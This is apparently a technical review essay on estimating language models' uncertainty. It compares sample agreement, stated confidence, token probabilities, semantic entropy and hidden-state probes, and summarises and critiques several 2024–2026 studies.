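With two samples, agreement is 1 if the answers match and 0.5 if they don't. Many answers therefore get the same score, and AUROC gives only half credit when a correct answer ties with an incorrect one.

Suppose that two samples agree on 90% of the questions where the chosen answer is right and on 50% of those where it is wrong. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. The right one scores higher in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of such pairs and lower in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, and the remaining 50% are ties:

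AUROC of agreement = 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70

Now add a second score that ranks the right answer higher in 70% of the tied pairs:

AUROC with ties broken = 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.80

Two mediocre signals have produced a fairly good one, and the second never had to overrule the first.

The equal-weight formula does nearly the same thing. The combined score is half the stated confidence plus 0.5 if the samples agree, or plus 0.25 if they disagree. An answer with disagreeing samples therefore ranks above one with agreeing samples only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points higher, which is presumably rare. In practice the formula sorts answers by agreement, then by stated confidence within each group.

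Del and colleagues' tests of different weights support this reading. AUROC was nearly the same across a wide range of weights and fell only when one signal was left out entirely. At a weight of 0.9 on agreement, one extra vote out of eight adds 0.11 to the score, while the whole range of stated confidence covers only 0.10, so stated confidence can only break ties in agreement.

The STEM figures show how well stated confidence must break ties in agreement. With two samples, agreement's AUROC is (1 + a − b) / 2, where a is the share of right answers on which the samples agree and b is the same share for wrong answers. The published AUROC is 0.666, so a − b is 0.332. If a is 0.9, then b is about 0.57, and agreement is tied in 55% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. To reach the combined AUROC of 0.802, stated confidence must rank about 75% of those tied pairs correctly. That requirement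 stays between 72% and 77% if a is anywhere between 0.85 and 0.95. Stated confidence ranks 75.8% of all pairs correctly, so it seems to lose little of its power once two-sample agreement is known.

So tie-breaking arithmetically accounts for nearly all of the two-sample gain over agreement. But a large gain at two samples could appear whether stated confidence measures a different quantity from agreement or the same quantity more finely. Suppose a model's stated confidence were the exact probability it gives to its answer. That number would break ties very well, because two matching samples can't distinguish an answer with probability 0.95 from one with probability 0.7. Yet more sampling would eventually reveal the same information.

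### What the gain at eight samples shows

In STEM and humanities, adding agreement to two stated confidences raised the AUROC by about 0.045. Agreement should add nothing if stated confidence is an exact report of the answer distribution, so stated confidence is probably either a noisy report of that distribution or a measure of something else.

A noisy report should become less useful as samples accumulate, because agreement then measures the distribution more accurately. The gain over agreement does shrink, but about half of it remains when the number of samples rises from two to eight. It falls from 0.136 to 0.065 in STEM and from 0.116 to 0.057 in humanities.

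A rough extrapolation suggests that stated confidence adds information that agreement would miss even with unlimited samples. Eight samples still measure agreement coarsely. An answer with probability 0.95 will appear in all eight about 66% of the time, and agreement then treats it like an answer the model never varies. The extrapolation assumes that the shortfall in agreement's AUROC shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of samples. Fitted to the results at five and eight samples, it puts the limit for agreement alone at about 0.79 in STEM, 0.75 in humanities and 0.79 in mathematics without AIME. The combined scores at eight samples are already higher, at 0.820, 0.770 and 0.856. A pool of ten samples is too small to check the extrapolation.

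Agreement also adds information that stated confidence lacks. The gain from adding it to stated confidence barely declines with more samples, from 0.044 to 0.037 in STEM and from 0.045 to 0.044 in humanities. If the errors in stated confidence were mostly random, averaging eight ratings should have left agreement with less to correct. Some of these errors probably recur from trace to trace. A model may state the same confidence when it argues for one answer as when it argues for another, and only comparing the two answers shows that they conflict.

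Del and colleagues instead infer that agreement and stated confidence capture different information when there are few samples and converge as more are added. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ, which compares how they order each pair of questions) started low and rose with the number of samples. It was also lower in mathematics than elsewhere.

Coarseness alone could produce much of this pattern. When one score has two values and the other has no ties, the usual tie-corrected form of τ can't exceed

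√(2p(1 − p))

where p is the share of questions on which the two samples agree. If p is 0.5 the ceiling is 0.71, and if p is 0.9 it is 0.42. More samples give agreement more levels and raise the ceiling. Easy questions lower it, and the models answered about 94% of the two larger mathematics sets correctly. Stated confidence also has ties, so the true ceilings will differ, but a low correlation at two samples is weak evidence that the signals carry different information. The gain that remains at eight is better evidence.

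In the same paper, Del and colleagues also tested having the model reread its finished trace and judge the answer, instead of drawing another sample. They compared three such judges with three ways of asking for confidence along with the answer. In mathematics and humanities, the best judge beat the best direct request by less than 0.01, and in STEM it did slightly worse. The extra pass brought almost no benefit, although it could use up to 60,000 tokens. Sampling a new trace and answer helped much more, which is hard to explain if only the amount of compute matters.

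In the earlier matched-token test, whose short traces came from GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, long reasoning weakened agreement as a signal. This suggests that a system could take its answer and stated confidence from one long trace, then measure how often many short samples agree with that answer. The main experiments don't test this combination, since every sample in them reasons at length. It might also work badly, because a model's answer distribution is different when it reasons briefly.

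### Trading samples for judgements

The experiments above add stated confidence to samples a system has already drawn. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) instead divides a fixed budget between sampling and stated confidence. With a budget of ten, the method uses five for ordinary samples and five for distractors, which are rival answers the model writes itself. The model also states its confidence in each rival. If it is 90% sure of its answer, London, and 80% sure of a rival, Cambridge, at least one figure must be wrong, so the method scales down its confidence in London.

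On SimpleQA's factual questions, GPT-4.1's rescaled confidence had an AUROC of 0.729 alone and 0.786 when combined with agreement. Other divisions of the budget worked about as well as an equal split. Ten units of budget don't necessarily mean equal numbers of tokens, since each distractor requires both a rival answer and a judgement of it. Still, the result favours combining two different measurements over repeating one, and it comes from a model that isn't trained to write long reasoning traces.

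Smaller or broader tests agree only loosely. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. Averaging the signals' ranks gave the lowest calibration error, 0.13. This low error means little because averaging ranks centres the scores near 50% regardless of the model's confidence, which makes calibration depend heavily on the test's difficulty. With only 50 questions, all the differences fall within wide margins of error.

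Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods that need only a model's text output. Hybrid methods did well in most settings, though no method was best in all of them. When the possible answers were known in advance, methods that directly used the list of answers had a clearer advantage. Wang and Zhang rate computation only as low, medium or high, so we can't tell from their ranking how much of the hybrids' success came from using more computation.

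### Token probabilities and meanings

Samples also come with token probabilities, if the provider exposes them. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested whether these probabilities could help when the sampled answers all mean the same thing. They used four models and seven question sets, usually with ten samples per question. The sets ranged from trivia to summaries of financial texts and amounts on handwritten cheques.

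Semantic entropy is zero when all the samples fall into one group, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. It was zero for 39% of the questions on which the model hallucinated in AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and for 99% of those in the financial summaries. No cut-off on semantic entropy can separate these errors from right answers on which all the samples agree.

Pawar and colleagues built a score called TopK from the probabilities of the same samples:

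TopK = average token entropy + variance across samples of the average token log-probability

Among the single-group questions, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for good answers on six of the seven sets. But across the sets, 21% to 56% of these hallucinations scored below the median good answer. An uninformative score would put 50% there, so TopK ranged from quite useful to useless depending on the set.

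Some of the blind spot comes from the grouping, which hid useful disagreement between the samples. Pawar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were similar enough. Two summaries that differ in one figure have almost identical embeddings, and so do "December 15, 2022" and "December 15, 2021". A graded version of the entropy, which uses the similarities directly instead of forming groups, had an AUROC of 0.750 on the financial summaries with GPT-5.4, compared with 0.492 for ordinary semantic entropy. On the cheques, the graded version scored 0.774 and the ordinary version 0.500.

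They also tried several combinations. CoCoA multiplies an answer's negative log-likelihood by its average dissimilarity to the samples. Stacked is a classifier that uses token and meaning features and is trained on labelled examples from the same question set. The table gives averages over the seven sets for one version of each combination.

| AUROC | Signal | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
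| Semantic entropy | meanings, in groups | 0.508 | 0.550 |
| Graded entropy | meanings, by similarity | 0.572 | 0.647 |
| TopK | token probabilities | 0.627 | 0.695 |
| CoCoA | both | 0.632 | 0.677 |
| Stacked | both, with training | 0.670 | 0.679 |

Across 26 pairings of model and question set, Stacked led or tied in 11 and CoCoA in seven. Pawar and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of signal complement each other, but the averages support this only modestly. With GPT-5.4, TopK alone did better than either combination. With GPT-4.1-mini, Stacked led TopK by 0.043, but mostly because of SQuAD, a reading test where response length was the best predictor of errors. Without SQuAD, Stacked averages 0.655 and TopK 0.657. On every question set, the top method's margin of error overlapped with at least one other method's.

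The study also lacks the comparisons that made the work on reasoning models informative. It doesn't test the likelihood of a single answer without the dissimilarity term, or a classifier trained only on token features, so it can't show how much the information about meaning helped.

TopK's success with GPT-5.4 also makes the distinction between the two kinds of signal less clear. The provider returned only one candidate for each token, so the entropy term was zero and the score depended only on the variance in average log-probability across samples. That score reached 0.812 on the cheques and 0.721 on finance and law questions. It needed repeated samples but did not compare their answers.

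## Whether a model can report its own answer distribution

Combining sample agreement with the model's stated confidence works better than using either alone, but those experiments don't show where the stated number comes from. The model might be reporting how often it would give the same answer if asked repeatedly, or it might be judging the answer afresh, much as it would an answer from another source.

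A model's stated confidence in an answer can predict correctness well without matching how often that answer appears in its samples. In the birthplace example, a model that answers London in 60% of samples might give its confidence as 80%. That confidence could be perfectly calibrated and still differ from the sample frequency by 20 points. So a single pass could contain a usable confidence signal even if the model can't report its answer distribution.

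### A signal that forms just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. They showed the model a trivia question and the short answer it had given earlier, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The prompt ended in a colon, and the model's next token gave the rating.

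The experiments focus on two tokens, the line break right after the answer and the final colon. A model computes each token's hidden state using only that token and the ones before it. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so its hidden state can't depend on that request. If changing this state predictably raises or lowers the rating, the model must have computed something like confidence before the request.

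The first test was steering, which adds a chosen vector to a hidden state. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the hidden state at the line break over 25 questions with the highest ratings and subtracted the average over 25 with the lowest. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the difference couldn't simply encode whether an answer was correct. Adding this vector at the line break on other questions raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

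Patching tests whether restoring a state is enough to restore a behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which dropped the confidence ratings to the lowest level. They then restored the original state of only the line break, at one layer. At layer 25, this recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state instead recovered none.

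The researchers also swapped the line break's state between questions to test whether it carried a confidence level or details of the answer. Inserting the state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised ratings. Because any swapped state brings in details of another question, they used swaps between questions with similar ratings as a control. The shifts were larger than in the control, which makes this the best evidence that the state represents confidence itself.

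Attention lets the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens, and researchers blocked chosen connections to trace the path of the confidence signal. With a short prompt asking for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant connection. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%, mainly at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, at layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that the confidence signal forms at the line break from the answer's tokens and moves to the colon at later layers.

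But most ratings stayed the same after each cut, so the line break can't be the only route. With the longer ten-level prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect, probably because the signal also passed through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call stored confidence the dominant mechanism, but not the only one. They found similar effects at the line break in a smaller Qwen model and in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

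This set-up also differs from ordinary use. The prompt opened by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before, which could have led it to evaluate that answer. The experiments show that confidence forms while the model reads a finished answer, before any request to rate it. Confidence probably also forms when a model writes an answer to a plain question, but the main experiments don't isolate that case.

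### What the signal contains

Stated confidence could have been logit confidence converted into words. To check, Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict the ratings from six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the variance. Together these explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the line break's hidden state explained a further 38%. Most of the information about the rating in that hidden state is therefore missing from the token probabilities of that one answer.

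The extra 38% might still include information about the answer's total probability over all its wordings, because Kumaran and colleagues didn't draw repeated samples to estimate that total. Adding a seventh predictor, the share of samples that agree with the answer, would test this directly.

The 38% also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where changing the line break had the most effect. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and Kumaran and colleagues could decode confidence even at tokens where steering had no effect. The interventions are therefore better evidence of what drives the rating than the variance figures, which are more useful for showing what the state contains.

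The rating was still a worse error detector than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored signal as a richer evaluation than token probability, but some of what it adds may be bias. If a model rated every answer about sport too highly, for example, that would also create variance in the ratings that token probabilities don't explain.

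These results contradict the strict form of Podolak and Verma's claim, that no latent confidence exists before a model explores alternatives. At least for short factual answers, a readable signal seems to exist before exploration. The results are consistent with a weaker claim, that exploration adds a lot to this signal, since DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings on factual questions became much more informative once it reasoned.

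Results from Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral, are consistent with this account. Patching and swapping the state at the line break after its answer still affected the ratings. Replacing that state with an average had no more effect than the control, apparently because the model could recover the signal from its reasoning trace. Confidence became easier to decode as the trace went on and was easiest to decode at its last token. Podolak and Verma would expect this rise, but it could also occur just because the trace was approaching the answer the model would then rate.

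### Between the signal and the stated number

A model may encode useful information about its accuracy and still state an inaccurate confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two linear probes on hidden states, one to predict how often the model answered a question correctly over 50 samples and the other to predict its stated confidence. On Qwen2.5-7B, both probes predicted well on new questions (R² of 0.55 and 0.85), but their weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states a confidence.

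Perpendicular weights are weaker evidence for this than they look. If the probes have weights w and v, the correlation between their outputs is

wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw × vᵀΣv)

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. Cosine similarity is the same formula with Σ left out. Hidden states have thousands of strongly correlated dimensions, so two perpendicular probes can give similar outputs. The probes also came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence before any answer. Kumaran and colleagues studied ratings of a specific answer, so the two findings don't really conflict.

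Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for accuracy and confidence oppose each other when a model solves a problem and rates itself in one generation (a cosine of −0.63, against +0.26 when it only rates itself). If those directions determined the ratings directly, wrong answers would get higher ratings than right ones. Yoon and colleagues found no such reversal when their models reasoned and rated themselves in one generation.

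Other components inside a model may raise its stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) replaced wrong answers to which two 3-billion-parameter models had assigned high confidence with the correct ones. They kept the cases where this lowered confidence and looked for the components responsible for the difference. Intervening on the top ten components cut calibration error on one trivia set from 0.492 to 0.111 for the Qwen model and from 0.570 to 0.018 for the Llama model.

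Given how the cases were selected, though, some of these components might carry a faithful report of a mistaken belief. If stated confidence tracked the model's answer distribution, replacing a wrong answer that the model would usually give with a right one that it would rarely give should lower the rating. The very low calibration error is also little evidence of how well the model rates right answers above wrong ones. The Llama model's Brier score at that setting was 0.161, about what a model would get by stating 20% for every answer and being right on 20% of them.

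### Testing a description against further samples

Describing the spread of its answers is harder for a model than rating one of them, and it requires a different test. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test for summaries in ordinary language, such as "probably London, but possibly Cambridge or Bristol".

Their definition of an ideal summary uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let A₁ to A_N be sampled answers, S a summary of them, and B one further answer from the same model. The summary is ideal if

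I(A₁, …, A_N; B) = I(S; B)

A summary passes the test if someone predicting the next answer would do as well with the summary as with the samples. This is equivalent to requiring the same prediction from both, p(B | A₁, …, A_N) = p(B | S). A summary that leaves out Cambridge fails, and so does one that adds Oxford or gives all three cities equal weight.

Comparing probabilities over whole answers is impractical, but Kirchhof and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, comparing predictions of single missing words is enough. They draw 50 answers and show them to a second model, the judge. They then draw another answer, say "The engineer was born in London", blank out "London" and have the judge predict the missing word. Given the samples, the judge should put about 60% on London and 30% on Cambridge. They repeat the prediction with the summary in place of the samples. The SelfReflect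 score, where lower is better, is the distance between the two predictions, averaged over the content words of 50 further answers per question.

The score separates summaries finely enough to be useful. It ranked a good summary above one with altered facts in 98.8% of pairs, and above one that only left out some possibilities or details in 93.2%. Its agreement with the majority of human raters (0.690, where 1 is perfect) was close to the raters' agreement with one another (0.723).

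### Prompting, reasoning and summarising samples

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models on 3,000 factual questions from three datasets. Their baseline was a single greedy answer with no mention of uncertainty. They compared it with three alternatives: a prompt asking for a summary of all the possible answers, the same request with reasoning first, and a summary that the model wrote after seeing 10 or 20 of its own samples. The baseline is strong because a single answer is the best possible summary when all of a model's samples agree. The samples all agreed on half the questions with Qwen2.5 72B and on 71% with Gemma 3 27B.

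| SelfReflect score × 1,000 (lower is better) | Greedy answer | Prompted summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |
| Average of 16 instruction-tuned models | 98 | 103 | 105 | 93 | 92 |
| Average of 4 reasoning models | 97 | – | 103 | 90 | 89 |

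On average, asking a model to describe its uncertainty produced a worse description of it than asking for one answer. After reasoning, only three of the 16 instruction-tuned models did better than their greedy answer, each by just two points, and those three had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Showing models samples of their own answers also improved scores by only a few points, but there may be little room for more improvement. When people summarised samples from Qwen2.5 72B, their summaries scored 90, while the model's own summaries scored 88 on the same questions.

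More compute alone doesn't explain these results. In 11 of the 16 models, summaries written after reasoning were less faithful than those from the plain prompt, despite the extra tokens. Sampling did have a larger budget than reasoning, with ten samples and a summary taking 3.65 seconds on average, compared with 2.48 seconds for a summary after reasoning. A longer reasoning trace might have done better, but the comparison between the two prompts gives no evidence of this.

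To see what went wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues checked whether Qwen2.5 72B's summaries listed several answers on the questions where its samples differed.

| Share of questions | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

They call the two nearly independent, but they are weakly related. The summary listed several answers on 85% of the questions where samples differed (39/46) and on 67% of those where samples agreed (36/54). As a detector of disagreement among samples, the summary would have an AUROC of about 0.59. The prompt asked for every possible answer, which presumably encouraged the model to list several even when its samples agreed.

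The extra answers from reasoning sometimes included a correct one that the greedy output lacked, even though the list as a whole misrepresented the model's answer distribution. On one of the datasets, summaries after reasoning included the correct answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for greedy answers and 76.0% for summaries of samples.

Training didn't help on new questions either. Kirchhof and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 summaries written from samples, and its scores improved on the training questions but not on new ones from the same dataset. The model may still have information about its answer distribution, because this experiment tested only whether one kind of training taught it to describe that distribution in prose. Nakkiran and colleagues' add-on learned to output some models' answer distributions from the question alone. Probes trained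 to predict the spread of samples from hidden states test for this information more directly.

### Stated distributions as separate judgements

A model can also describe a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to draw one outcome at a time from distributions given in the prompt. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, it answered A in all 200 calls. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and ranges from 0 to 1. Over five such tasks, the error averaged 0.52 for samples and 0.03 for written descriptions.

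Copying explains much of that 0.03, since the prompt contained the target. The survey test is more informative because its prompts didn't contain the results. On 100 opinion questions, GPT-4o's written estimate of the public's answers was 0.22 away from the real survey results, while pooled answers from 100 simulated respondents were 0.46 away. But the written estimate described the public's answers, not GPT-4o's own. In the 70/30 task, GPT-4o answered A every time, so an accurate report of its own outputs would have been 100% A.

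Training can also close such a gap by changing the samples. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small Qwen model to simulate a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8%. Training that rewarded outcomes the model produced too rarely and penalised those it produced too often cut this to 4.1%. After such training, the model's stated distribution would match its samples more closely even if the model had no better access to its own answer distribution.

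The same distinction applies to prompts that ask for a probability distribution over answers in one response. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025), the model reasons, lists every answer it considers possible and gives them probabilities that must add up to 1. For open-ended questions, the list includes a "None of the above" entry for the probability of all unlisted answers. The answer with the highest probability becomes the model's answer, and that probability is the confidence score.

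| Model and questions | AUROC: single confidence | AUROC: distribution | Calibration error: single confidence | Calibration error: distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.263 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1, open-ended | 0.679 | 0.718 | 0.277 | 0.100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, multiple choice | 0.689 | 0.733 | 0.241 | 0.143 |
| DeepSeek-V3, open-ended | 0.712 | 0.731 | 0.285 | 0.094 |
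| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.425 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B, open-ended | 0.645 | 0.681 | 0.630 | 0.331 |

The calibration error fell by 40% or more in every row, while AUROC mostly rose by less than 0.05. Some of the improvement comes from rescaling the probabilities. Without the requirement that they add up to 1, GPT-4.1's AUROC on multiple-choice questions was 0.680. Dividing the probabilities by their total afterwards raised it to 0.750, close to the 0.760 achieved with the requirement. On open-ended questions, the same division lowered AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674, so there it matters that the model itself makes the probabilities add up to 1.

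Wang and colleagues describe the output as the model's entire belief state, but they scored it only against the correct answers, not against repeated samples. Their results therefore support it as a judgement of correctness but don't show whether it matches the answer distribution. The SelfReflect results suggest that it often wouldn't, although they come from other models and prompts. Wang and colleagues also found that combining the stated distributions from up to 16 traces generally gave better confidence scores than using one. This hints at a mismatch, because a faithful report of a fixed answer distribution would be the same in every trace, and combining reports would add nothing. Part of the gain may instead come from better answers, since the combination also acts as a vote.

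Mathematics is the clearest failure. On olympiad problems, asking Qwen3-4B for a distribution gave an AUROC of 0.653, compared with 0.741 for a single stated confidence, and accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way a derivation leads step by step to one result, which leaves few plausible rivals to list. Reinforcement learning raised the AUROC to 0.775, about level with a single confidence after similar training (0.776). For valid distributions, the reward was

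reward = c − (confidence − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

The formula has no term for the model's answers in other samples, so the model was trained to judge correctness but not to describe its own answer distribution.

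## Training one pass to predict what sampling would show

Models do badly when asked to describe the spread of their own answers in prose, even after training on such descriptions. Researchers can instead train a small separate model to estimate the spread from the language model's hidden state at the end of a question. To get training data, they sample many answers to each of a few thousand questions and measure how much the answers vary. If the estimates are accurate on new questions, the hidden state contained information about the spread before the language model began answering.

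The prompt and the weights fix the answer distribution, so the information about what sampling would show is, in one sense, already present before the model generates an answer. But working it out might have required generating the answers. If a predictor succeeds, then a small calculation on one hidden state is enough for at least a rough estimate.

The sampling then happens once, during training. Drawing ten samples for each of 2,000 questions takes 20,000 generations, and a system that would otherwise draw ten samples per question saves that many after 2,000 live questions.

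Numerical forecasts are the clearest case because their spread is easy to measure. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) sampled 100 continuations of each number series from Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model that writes numbers digit by digit. They then trained a small network to predict the samples' quantiles (the values below which 5%, 25%, 50% and so on of the samples fall). On synthetic series, the predicted 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's samples. A similar network trained to predict the mean was about as accurate at forecasting the true next value as the average of 20 to 25 samples. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) applies the same idea to speed up text generation, with a predictor that estimates the probability of a meaning from hidden states.

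### Semantic entropy probes

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to answers in words. For each training question, the model writes one greedy answer, and the researchers store a hidden state from the last token of either the question or the answer. The model then writes ten more answers at temperature 1, and the researchers compute the discrete semantic entropy of those ten.

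Next they turn the entropies into two labels, high and low. The threshold γ is the one that makes each group as uniform as possible, by minimising

Σ (SE − average of the low group)² + Σ (SE − average of the high group)²

where each sum runs over the questions in its own group. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90 and 1.61. Splitting them between 0.33 and 0.90 gives a total of 0.32. Moving the split up one place gives 0.54, and moving it down one gives 0.82, so the threshold goes between 0.33 and 0.90.

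The last step is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state h:

P(high entropy | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets the weights w, one for each number in h, and the constant b. The labels come from the model's own samples, so the training questions don't need known correct answers. At run time the probe needs one multiplication per weight.

On four open models and four question sets, probes that used the hidden state after a short answer separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Probes that used only the question did slightly worse. Kossen and colleagues then checked whether the probe's estimates change when the model's uncertainty does. They gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and cut its average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates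 fell too, although its training data included no prompts with passages. This is encouraging, but the probe might react to any passage, so an irrelevant one would have been a useful control.

### Spread and correctness as training targets

A probe can also learn to predict directly whether the answer is right. This correctness probe and the entropy probe caught wrong answers about equally well on questions like those in training. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe. When Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the others, the entropy probe did better in all six combinations, by 0.022 to 0.105. Semantic entropy computed from sampled answers still did better than either probe.

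Their explanation is that spread is a property of the model, so it should look similar in the hidden states across tasks. A correctness probe may instead pick up facts about its training set, such as which subjects the model handles badly.

Vathul, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Shed-Hd*, found the opposite with Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model. Correctness probes beat entropy probes on all three question sets, with an average macro-F1 of 0.69 against 0.64 on familiar data and 0.61 against 0.58 on new data. But macro-F1 depends on the cut-off as well as the ranking, and it puts entropy probes at a disadvantage because the best cut-off between high and low entropy may not be a good one between right and wrong answers. The entropy probes' scores also fell slightly less on new data, which fits the earlier result, though only weakly.

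A predictor's input may matter as much as its training target. Vathul and colleagues trained a detector to predict correctness from the model's uncertainty about each of the first 64 tokens of a single answer. Its average score fell only from 0.69 to 0.67 on new question sets. A predictor trained on correctness can evidently transfer well when its input reveals less about the subject of the question.

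One pass can also supply both an entropy score and a correctness score. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, trained a probe for each on the last token of the question, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the entropy probe had an average AUROC of 0.745 and the correctness probe 0.801. A logistic regression on the two scores averaged 0.824, almost the same as full semantic entropy with ten samples (0.826). On two sets of medical questions, the combined score did worse than sampling (0.73 against 0.76, and 0.66 against 0.70). Each test set had only about 150 questions, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

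Adding the correctness probe to full semantic entropy raised the average AUROC on TriviaQA to 0.839 but lowered it on both medical sets. This combination should have helped too, because the two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.34 to 0.54 on TriviaQA. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues fitted the combination on the same questions as the probe, which made the probe look more reliable than it was and probably contributed to the drop.

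### Predicting a distribution over meanings

In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor that outputs a distribution over answer meanings, rather than the single number an entropy probe outputs. Distillation usually means training a small "student" model to reproduce the output of a larger "teacher", but here the teacher is the language model's own set of sampled answers.

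The researchers first convert each sampled answer into an embedding, a vector z that represents its meaning, and compress it to 16 dimensions. The student, a small neural network, reads the hidden state h at the last token of the question and outputs a mixture of K bell curves over the space of meanings:

q(z | h) = Σ πₖ(h) × N(z; μₖ(h), σₖ²(h)), summed over the K curves

Each curve has a weight π, a centre μ and a width σ in each dimension. For the engineer's birthplace, an ideal student would place narrow peaks where answers meaning London, Cambridge and Bristol lie, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

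The training loss for a question with 32 sampled answers is

loss = −(1/32) × Σ log q(zₛ | h), summed over the samples s

and training minimises its average over all questions. The loss is low when the student puts high density where the samples fell. With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, the best possible q is the distribution that produced the samples.

To get a single uncertainty score, Phillips, Wu and colleagues use a variant called the order-2 Rényi entropy:

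H₂ = −log ∫ q(z | h)² dz

For a list of separate answers, the integral becomes the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two random samples agree. In the birthplace example that chance is 0.46, so H₂ is 0.78 nats. Ordinary entropy has no exact formula for a mixture of bell curves, but this variant does:

H₂ = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ πⱼ N(μᵢ; μⱼ, σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

With ten curves the double sum has 100 terms, so the student can go from hidden state to entropy without drawing a single sample.

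The experiments covered seven open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and SmolLM families. For each model, the researchers used 4,000 training questions from TriviaQA and 4,000 from MMLU, and sampled 128,000 answers per question set. The students had 0.6 to 10 million parameters.

If C is the cost of processing one token with the language model, the run-time costs are roughly

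sampling: S × (question tokens + answer tokens) × C, plus the comparisons of meaning

student: question tokens × C, plus the student itself

For a 20-token question with ten 27-token answers, sampling processes 470 tokens, or 290 if the system processes the question only once. The student needs only the 20 question tokens, which the model must process anyway before answering, so the only extra computation is running the student. Even the largest student takes roughly 1/800 of the operations that an 8-billion-parameter model needs for one token.

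The table gives average AUROC for detecting wrong answers over the seven models. Teacher dispersion is the standard deviation of the 32 answer vectors.

| Score | Samples at run time | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Correctness probe | none | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Entropy probe | none | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Teacher dispersion | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Student | none | 0.708 | 0.623 |

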